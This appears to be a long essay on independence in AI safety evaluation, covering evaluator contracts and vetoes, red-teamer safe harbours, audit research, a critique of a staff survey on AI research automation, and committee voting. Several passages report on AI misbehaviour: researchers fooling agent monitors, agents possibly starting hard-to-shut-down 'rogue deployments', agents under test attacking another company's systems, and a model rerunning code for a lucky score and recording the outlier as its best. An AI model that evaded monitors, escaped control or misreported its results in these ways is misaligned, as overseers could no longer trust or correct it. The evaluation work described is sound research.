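- Access: the developer chooses which versions of the model, documents and staff the evaluator sees. An evaluator who hopes for wider access next time has a reason not to annoy the people who grant it.
- Time: suppose a tester needs 100 hours of probing on average to find a way around a safeguard, with luck deciding when it comes. A 40-hour week finds it 33% of the time, and four weeks find it 80% of the time. After either test, an unlucky evaluator can truthfully write "we found no way around the safeguard".
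- Pay: even a fee that does not depend on the result makes the developer a customer, and people who sell a service usually try to keep customers happy.
- Confidentiality: an evaluator who cannot publish the evidence for a strong claim may prefer a weaker claim that they can support in public.
- The right to publish: if the developer has to approve the text, the evaluator may leave out sentences that they expect it to reject.
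- The next contract: under the earlier formula for when it pays to object, suppose that missing a real danger would cost the evaluator 9 points of reputation. If an unwelcome false alarm loses them one of ten equal clients, at a cost of 1 point, they speak up once they put the chance of danger above 10%. If it loses them their only client, at a cost of 10 points, they wait until the chance is above 53%.

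An evaluator who takes no money has the same problem with the next contract if they can't do their research without the developer's models.

Short tests are common. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists several from official reports. The nonprofit evaluator METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week and had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days for GPT-5.5.

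Contracts have also restricted what evaluators can publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. The agreements required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. They also defined both the testers' own work and the contract terms as confidential, so testers could not freely tell readers what the terms were. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offered to pay every tester, though some declined, and never made payment depend on the results.

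### An unused veto

Terms for outside evaluators loosened during 2026, and METR's work shows most of the changes. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR received non-public material on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and published its review in May.

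Anthropic could redact sensitive information and had a general veto over publication. It used neither power, although METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report, mainly a survey of its own staff, was inadequate. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests.

A veto can matter even when nobody uses it, because the reviewer writes with it in mind. Using it can also distort what the public sees. Suppose ten evaluators review a developer's models, three find serious faults, and the developer blocks two of those three reviews. The public sees eight reviews, only one of them critical. Anthropic made it harder to block a review unnoticed by letting METR say publicly that one was under way.

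When evaluators share drafts with the developer, the developer can fix a fault before anyone reads about it, which is good for safety but makes the original work look better than it was. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed three significant issues, down from six in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the original six. In spring 2026 METR dealt with this by publishing two reviews, one of the report it had received and one of the report as it expected Anthropic to revise it. METR recommended that people read the first.

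### No veto, but a silent exit

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

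The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the report. METR sent them a draft one week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. But any company could have left the project without the public knowing, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. METR also mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions.

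METR was unusually open about how relying on good relationships with companies affected its work. It wrote that this reliance influenced both the silent exit and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Any careful author cuts weak claims, so what matters is whether METR would have cut a flattering claim that was equally weak. An outsider can't check this. The missing comparisons are a more definite loss, since a regulator or customer would find them useful.

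### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and could publish its conclusions without a company veto. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team worked the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees over eleven weeks, starting on August 12, and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

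METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

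OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with four embedded assessors, outside organisations whose staff work inside the developer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not comparable to that.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. OpenAI can also ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce can report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive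 the unredacted findings.

Transluce and OpenAI intend a larger assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still depends on OpenAI for the second, and a harsh report could prevent it from getting wider access.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has better terms in some respects. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo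 can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

The restrictions on talking to staff attracted criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. An employee who knows something awkward for the company may well keep quiet if the company will find out that they talked to an assessor.

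OpenAI's agreement with METR covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Even so, a possible purchase gives an evaluator's owners a reason to stay on good terms with the buyer.

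| | METR's review of the February risk report | METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Yes, unused | No, but companies could leave silently | No | No general veto; Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Allowed, none made | Allowed; METR noted it only if highly relevant | Allowed; METR could disclose it | OpenAI can request it; Apollo and Transluce can explain its effect |
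| Delay | Publication waited for Anthropic's review | One week's notice | Published a week after the work ended | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Scope | One section of one report | Risks from agents inside four companies | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | A separate topic for each assessor |
| Payment | METR relies on donors | METR relies on donors | None, but free use of models | None for Transluce, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |

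Delays in publishing assessors' findings need a limit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix faults before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a fault that criminals could exploit. But if the model is already on sale, a two-month delay also means customers use it for two months without knowing about the fault.

### Red-teamers without a contract

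Many people who look for faults in AI systems have no agreement with the developer. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot explain how to build a bomb usually breaks the terms of service. The developer may threaten legal action or close the account, which can end a study halfway through. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he published evidence that its image generator could reproduce images from well-known films.

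*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows set rules for disclosing faults. The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts from suspension. Universities or other trusted bodies could decide who qualifies, or researchers could have a fair way to appeal, to stop developers from favouring friendly researchers. Some developers already had safe harbours, but these mainly covered traditional security research, such as finding ways to steal data, and did not clearly protect people who study harmful or biased answers.

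In a second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues also proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared system for sending reports to every affected company, because a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others.

Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. Anthropic and OpenAI have both paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Participants in these programmes have permission to try, so they don't have to fear suspension. But the developer chooses which faults to pay for, and OpenAI's 2025 programme on biological risks required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so they could not freely publish what they found. In January 2026 the bug-bounty platform HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research, but it protects researchers only when they test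 the systems of companies that have adopted it.

If testing for a fault could get researchers' accounts suspended, they may avoid doing it, so a safety reviewer should treat a lack of outside reports about the fault as very weak evidence that the model does not have it.

### What financial auditing has learned

Accountants who audit a company's books have the same conflict of interest, and researchers have studied them for much longer. Wang reviews this work as background to the experiment on AI auditors described earlier. In one study, pressure from a superior made auditors more willing to sign off on a materially wrong balance, while peer pressure made no significant difference. In other studies, client pressure led auditors to propose smaller corrections.

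Client pressure can also work against the client. Excessive pressure led some auditors to propose larger corrections, and intimidation made auditors more sceptical. Career worries made auditors more cautious about important clients, perhaps because a failure there would do them the most damage. Wang also cites a review of research from 2015 to 2025, which found that the effects depend on context. An AI evaluator with a single powerful client could therefore become either more lenient or stricter, though the evidence on auditors gives a chair good reason to check for leniency.

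Rotation is one remedy. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied a similar rule in China, using records of the corrections that auditors required. Corrections were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The increase in the departing partner's last year suggests that auditors are stricter when they know someone else will soon read their files.

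Replacing the whole firm loses more knowledge. Cameran and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, studied Italy, where listed companies had to change audit firms after nine years. The quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. An AI developer could get some of the benefit of rotation while losing less knowledge by keeping the evaluating organisation but changing the person who leads the work, and by having a second organisation re-examine a sample of its findings.

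Companies generally still pay for their own financial audits, so the best evidence for separate payment comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and many of the reported readings fell just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised experiment with a different system. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under this system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

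The experiment changed how auditors were paid, chosen and checked all at once, so it can't show how much separate payment achieves alone. An emission reading is much easier to repeat than a judgment about whether a model is dangerous. Still, the drop is large enough that a regulator designing AI audits should consider making all three changes together.

METR's donors already give it some funding that is separate from the developers, but they can't give it access to a model. Friendship can also influence an evaluator who takes no money from a developer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.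 Gyges thinks that METR would probably fail to meet that standard, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has there.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes an Illinois law that is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Developers covered by the law will not be able to avoid scrutiny by declining to renew a voluntary pilot. But if a developer can still choose and pay its auditor, it could reward a lenient one with next year's contract, as the factories in Gujarat could.

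### What a distant evaluator would miss

The argument for accepting some dependence is that evaluators who stay outside may never find the most important facts. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final model could not have caught the causes of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which agents under test attacked another company's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators also need to see how a company monitors the models its own staff use.

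METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic and tested the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so a current model would find it very hard to do the same. An outsider without access to the monitoring software could not have learned either fact.

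Access also revealed a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just under 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns models that compress two years of progress into one.

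METR then publicly disagreed with its host. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said it was plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. This is good evidence that an embedded evaluator can still contradict the developer.

It is weaker evidence about what would happen if more were at stake. In all three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports described here, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low or very low, so none of its criticisms gave Anthropic a reason to withdraw a model. Nobody has yet seen how these arrangements work when an evaluator wants to call a model too dangerous to release and the developer disagrees.

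Redactions also limit how much the public gains from an evaluator's access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. If METR and Anthropic interpret redacted data differently, other researchers can't help settle who is right.

On balance the access seems worth having, since a fully independent evaluator would have missed both the weak monitors and the private estimate. A developer that wants people to believe the results can reduce the dependence through the contract:

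- The evaluator may always publish its overall verdict, the terms it worked under, and a list of the requests that the developer refused. This will sometimes embarrass the developer.
- Access lasts for a fixed period, and the developer must give a public reason for ending it early. The cost is that a poor evaluator stays longer.
- The developer can delay publication only to fix a named fault, and only up to a limit such as 30 days. Some faults will take longer to fix, so the evaluator may have to leave out the details that an attacker could use.
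- A board committee decides whether to renew the agreement, without asking the team responsible for the launch whether it liked the findings. The committee will need its own way of judging the quality of the work, such as having a second evaluator repeat part of it.

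## Asking staff whether a model has become dangerous

METR found the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report inadequate, objecting mainly to a survey that asked 16 Anthropic employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon do the job of an entry-level researcher. People who work with a model every day know things about it that an outside evaluator can't learn in a week, but they also work for the company that wants to release it.

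### Why Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic had automated tests for ruling out that a model had reached its entry-level researcher threshold, since a model that failed them could hardly do an entry-level researcher's job. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one test, the model has to make low-level code run faster, and Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up would take an expert about 40 hours. Anthropic reported in the model's system card that Opus 4.6 sped the code up 427-fold with an experimental scaffold (software that gives a model tools and organises its work) and 190-fold with the usual one. On a set of small research projects it scored 0.61, just over the limit of 0.60.

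A model that passes these tests may still be unable to do the job. The tests are short and have clear goals, while a researcher can spend weeks on a vague problem. The results therefore no longer settled the question, and Anthropic relied mainly on the survey.

### Sixteen answers

The survey asked whether better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This one deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure. Anthropic acknowledged that people with little experience of a model can't judge it well.

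| Answer | At first | After Anthropic contacted five people |
|---|---|---|
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Unlikely within three months (below 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic contacted the five people who had not answered "unlikely". It had reason to check, because several had given other answers that conflicted with that one. Some thought the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection.

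The system card gave both the first answers and the conclusion, but Anthropic's risk report gave only the conclusion: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR then learned that one of the five had never directly said that the model didn't meet the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but Anthropic had still counted a missing answer as a no. METR called this a significant issue in its original review. It suggested reporting that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

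A model that crossed the threshold needed third-level security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and the written case about the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already promised to write such a case for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on subjective judgments like this one. A "yes" from the staff would therefore have required little more of the company, so there is less reason to suspect that it needed a "no".

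### How much METR's criticisms matter

METR graded its objections by seriousness and did not rank those about social pressure highest. It rated the answer scale a significant problem. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw a 1% chance and someone who saw a 49% chance had to tick the same box. Fifteen ticks in that box could mean that the threshold is far away, or that the company has a nearly even chance of crossing it within three months.

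METR also doubted that staff can estimate such things accurately, a problem that neutral wording would not solve. Its experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical of what people say about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical when staff had to guess what a model they had barely used could do with better tools.

The question was also too narrow. If AI systems ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the research direction, progress could speed up enormously, yet every respondent could still truthfully say that the model could not replace a researcher.

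METR considered the wording a minor problem. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and began it by telling staff that their answers were a main input on ruling ASL-4 in or out. ASL-4 is Anthropic's name for its next level of safeguards. METR didn't think stating the purpose was wrong, but thought the title and opening could nudge people towards ruling ASL-4 out. In the table containing the main question, Anthropic asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so respondents could see what their employer expected.

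METR considered the selective follow-up another minor issue. It was concerned that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. But following up only with people who gave one answer can skew the count even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose 4 of 16 people think the model will meet the threshold and 12 don't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. Three people from each group then tick "likely", so the first count is six. If the company talks only to those six, the three who misread the question correct themselves and the count drops to three. If it talks to all 16, the count ends at the correct number, four.

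Following up only on worrying answers also affects the next survey. Employees who notice the pattern can avoid a conversation with the survey team by ticking "unlikely", much as raters can save time by agreeing with the majority if only dissenters have to explain themselves.

METR thought 16 responses were too few, though it rated this a minor issue too. Even if nobody in a random sample of 16 believes that a model meets a threshold, as many as a fifth of all staff could believe it does. But a bigger sample would help less than one might expect, because colleagues share tools and impressions of the model. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, then by the formula for the effective number of reviewers, 16 employees are equivalent to about 2.9 independent judges and 60 employees to only 3.2. The better reason to ask more people is to compare departments, since a model could replace researchers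 in one field well before it could replace those in others.

These criticisms don't show that anyone gave in to pressure. METR wrote that it had no reason to expect that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on employees, though it had seen only summaries of them. It also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic's private material, including examples of the model's mistakes, also supported that conclusion.

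### Eighteen answers and one officer

By April 2026, Anthropic had dropped the entry-level threshold, but its survey about Claude Mythos Preview still asked about entry-level researchers. Anthropic reported that 1 of 18 respondents thought the model could already replace one, and that 4 gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on scaffolding.

Anthropic did not ask anyone to clarify their answers this time, but wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall if it did, as they had for Opus 4.6. This encourages readers to discount the five worrying answers, which nobody checked. The only grounds for discounting them come from the Opus 4.6 follow-up, which could hardly have raised the numbers.

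Anthropic called the results consistent with Mythos Preview not being a drop-in replacement. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos the System Card*, objected that Anthropic should instead have asked whether the results ruled out the model being a replacement, and he thought they did not.

Both descriptions can be true, as an example shows. Suppose 15% of staff would give a worrying answer about a model that can't do the job, and 50% would about a model that can. Then 5 worrying answers out of 18 are 2.4 times as likely if the model can't do the job. But many people may fail to notice what a model can do, especially if it needs new tools first. If only 30% would give a worrying answer about a capable model, the same result is 2.6 times as likely if the model is capable. Before sending out the survey, a company therefore has to write down how many worrying answers it would expect in each case. For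 Opus 4.6, Anthropic set no limit in advance and said only that it would broadly expect "many affirmative responses" across most or all of its research areas.

Anthropic said it based its decision on Mythos Preview mainly on its extensive use of the model, not on the survey. The model did not seem close to replacing its researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic described this as a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on talking to employees and watching research progress, and said the grounds for it were "inherently difficult" to make clear to others.

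One well-informed person may judge better than 18 people filling in a form. But nobody else can tell which conversations the officer relied on, or whether employees spoke as freely to the officer as they would have to each other. An employee who disagreed would have had no stated evidence to dispute. The system card did list examples of the model's failures, such as rerunning identical code many times in search of a lucky measurement and recording an outlier as its new best. These examples make the judgment easier to understand, but they can't show how often the model succeeds.

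Anthropic's check of staff claims about Mythos Preview was one-sided in the same way as the February follow-up. In the first weeks of internal use, employees claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller or different than employees had first thought. It acknowledged that checking only the positive claims "provides some selection bias". Such a check would miss any case where a researcher had given the model too little credit.

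That possibility matters because growth in Anthropic's capability measurements had sped up by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3, depending on where it split the trend. After interviewing the people involved, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Researchers have a reason to credit their own work over a model's help, so dated records of who proposed and tested each idea would have been stronger evidence. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support publicly, though it gave outside reviewers more detail.

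### What replaced the survey

In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. The September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 has no separate section for a staff survey, but it has sections on the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, a test called CoBench, other measures of research acceleration, the trend in general capability, and outside testing. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold because it did not observe a sustained doubling of progress due to AI and because the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. It reported that METR's tests gave consistent results.

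The August risk report shows a similar shift towards measurement. According to a news report on the investment site Webull, Anthropic had become less confident that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, because its most concrete tests were becoming less able to detect improvements. It raised its rating of the risk from automated research from very low in February to low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company saw signs that models' ability to do automated research was accelerating, and that it had a stronger internal model it did not plan to release.

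Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes scores from a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Scores like these are easier to compare between models than opinions are. But unless the company says in advance what score would mean a model can replace a researcher, people can interpret 62.8% as showing that Model 2 can or that it can't.

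Measurements did not end the disagreement, since METR still thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold in July. Someone has to interpret the figures, and the people who work with a model may notice a change before any test detects it. Staff surveys are therefore still worth running if they are better designed.

### A better survey

The redesign below uses METR's recommendations on wording, probabilities and sampling. It adds outside collection and an equal follow-up.

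| Part | Opus 4.6 survey | Redesigned survey |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" | "Research abilities of Opus 4.6" |
| Main question | Could the model be made into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months? | How likely is it that, within three months, the model could do a typical new researcher's whole job equally well, including week-long tasks? |
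| Possible answers | Lowest option covers 0 to 50% | Any number from 0 to 100% |
| Respondents | 16 staff from a deliberately broad range of roles | A random sample of technical staff, with heavy users as a separate group |
| Who collects the answers | Anthropic | An outside organisation |
| Follow-up | The five people with worrying answers | The same written questions for everyone |
| What the company publishes | First answers in the system card, only the outcome in the risk report | First and revised answers side by side, including missing ones |

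Before the main question, respondents classify two short cases. One might describe a model that finishes most one-day tasks alone but needs help on week-long ones. This model does not meet Anthropic's definition, and anyone who says it does sees the definition again before giving an estimate. This would catch many of the misunderstandings that Anthropic found only afterwards. Separate questions ask how much faster research would go if people only set its direction, and how long the respondent has used the model and in which version.

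A few days later, the outside organisation sends everyone the same three questions: what they understood the job to include, where they think the model would fail first, and what they now estimate. It does not tell them how others answered. The company sees only grouped results, because in a group of 16 a job title and one complaint about the model can identify someone.

The main drawbacks are that the outsiders need a confidentiality agreement and some knowledge of the company's research, and that the process might take two weeks when a launch is near. The company also can't ask a worried employee directly what they saw, although the outsiders can pass on questions. An employee who has found an urgent danger should report it directly and not wait for the survey.

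### How the 16 answers would read

Nobody knows what probabilities the 16 employees had in mind. The numbers below are invented, but the first answers fit the boxes that people ticked.

| Box ticked in the original survey | First estimate (%) | Estimate after the same follow-up for everyone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely (11 people) | 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 | 1, 2, 2, 5, 20, 10, 10, 15, 20, 30, 60 |
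| Likely (3 people) | 55, 60, 70 | 20, 30, 35 |
| Already possible (2 people) | 90, 95 | 25, no answer |
| Median | 17.5 | 20 |
| People at 50% or more | 5 of 16 | 1 of 15 |

In this example, four of the five worried employees lower their estimates, as Anthropic said the real ones did. But two of the people who ticked "unlikely" had imagined a harder job than the definition describes, and they raise their estimates, one of them to 60%. Anthropic's procedure would have missed this person because it contacted only the five worried employees.

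The published result would read: "After follow-up, one of 15 respondents put the chance at 50% or more. The median was 20%. One person, who had first said 95%, gave no revised estimate." This sounds much less reassuring than "none of the participants", although nearly all the respondents still think the model will probably fall short.

The number of people at 50% or more falls from five to one, but the median estimate barely moves. If all eleven people who ticked "unlikely" had meant 1% and not changed their estimates, the median would have been 1% both times, and Anthropic would have had much better grounds for ruling out the threshold. The boxes in the original survey could not distinguish that case from the actual one.

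The company also needs to decide beforehand how it will act on a median of 20%. If the threshold counts as crossed once the median reaches 10%, the model in the example would need the stronger safeguards with either set of answers, but it wouldn't need them with either set if the rule requires half the staff to say 50% or more. The more cautious 10% rule suits a case like Opus 4.6, where the extra safeguard was a written safety case that Anthropic prepared anyway. If crossing the threshold would stop a launch, the company has more reason to want other evidence as well.

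To find out whether staff estimates deserve this much weight, the survey can include forecasts that someone can check later. For example, staff could estimate the chance that the model will finish a named two-week project without help by the end of May. If events that staff rate at 20% happen half the time, readers of the next survey will know its estimates are probably too low.

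## Running the committee: written judgments, discussion and vote

A release committee may have test scores, an outside evaluator's report and a survey of staff estimates when it meets, and these may conflict. The order in which members write, talk and vote determines how much each of them hears from colleagues before committing to a judgment. In the procedure below, members first write their judgments privately, then share evidence, then cast final votes that stay hidden until everyone has voted.

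1. Each member reads the file and privately writes down how likely it is that the model is dangerous in the way under review, their main reasons, and any fact that would change their mind. A secretary who has no vote collects the answers.
2. The secretary circulates the reasons and evidence without the probabilities. If three people gave the same reason, it appears once, so nobody can count its supporters.
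3. The members discuss the case. They begin by questioning the people who ran the tests, then take up the points that only one member raised. The chair gives an opinion last.
4. The chair settles the exact wording of the question, and everyone votes at the same moment.
5. The secretary publishes both rounds to everyone who will rely on the verdict, along with each member's reason for changing their judgment or keeping it.

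Suppose five safety reviewers estimate the chance that a model could give a novice substantial help with a dangerous pathogen. Their private answers are 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The fifth reviewer noticed that most of the model's failures in the test were refusals, so the test may have measured the model's safeguards rather than its knowledge. The test team confirms this in the discussion, and the final answers are 30%, 35%, 40%, 40% and 60%. Anyone who reads both rounds can see that the other four reviewers moved toward the fifth's estimate because of a fact. If the final answers had been 10%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 15%, with no new fact on record, a reader would have good reason to ask the fifth reviewer why they lowered their estimate.

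The procedure adds perhaps a day to a review, mostly for the written round. It also doesn't fully conceal scores, because members can often guess a colleague's score from the reasons.

### The Delphi method

The idea of separate written rounds comes from the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A coordinator then sends everyone a summary, typically the median answer, the spread and some of the reasons, and the experts answer again. The coordinator stops when the answers no longer change much and takes the final median or average as the group's answer.

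In an early trial that Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 in the first round and from 167 to 360 in the fifth. Nobody could check the answers against a true figure, so the trial showed only that the method brought the experts' answers closer together.

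Later experiments used questions with known answers. Rowe and Wright reviewed them in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than the plain average of first answers in twelve comparisons, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, Delphi won five comparisons, lost one and tied two. Many of these experiments used students and simplified versions of the method, so they are only a rough guide to how a panel of specialists would do.

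Delphi reduces normative influence because nobody knows who gave which answer. It does less to reduce informational influence, since the summary shows each expert where the majority stands. A reviewer who estimated 60% and learns that the median is 10% may lower that estimate without having seen any new evidence.

Another version, usually called estimate-talk-estimate, lets people talk between the two private estimates. Gustafson and colleagues compared several methods in 1973 and found that groups using this one made the most accurate estimates, while groups that only exchanged written estimates did worst. This conflicts with Rowe and Wright's overall count, and one experiment can't settle the matter. In a newer variant, the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts see everyone's first estimates without names, discuss the differences, and make second private estimates,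 which are then averaged.

A model review will usually need live discussion. Reviewers may have to ask the test team what the model did in a particular run and then follow up on the answer, which would take weeks by questionnaire. The original Delphi method is better suited to reviewers who can't meet, or to a panel that one forceful member would otherwise dominate.

### The drug regulator's switch to simultaneous votes

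The strongest field evidence on voting order comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which consults panels of outside experts on its hardest decisions about drugs and medical devices. At a meeting that usually lasts a whole day, panel members question the manufacturer and FDA staff, discuss the evidence, and vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA then makes its own decision.

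Until 2007, members normally voted aloud in turn and explained their votes as they went. Newham and Midjord quote the transcript of a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, where the member the chair picked to go first said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." The manufacturer withdrew Vioxx five years later because of heart risks.

Under the new system, members vote at the same time, usually by pressing buttons, and give their names and reasons after voting closes. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) explains that when members vote in turn, earlier votes might influence later voters, perhaps without their noticing, especially in front of a passionate audience. It also recommends asking plain, neutral questions and not discussing their meaning during the vote. The agency rejected secret ballots because it wanted the public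 to know each expert's opinion.

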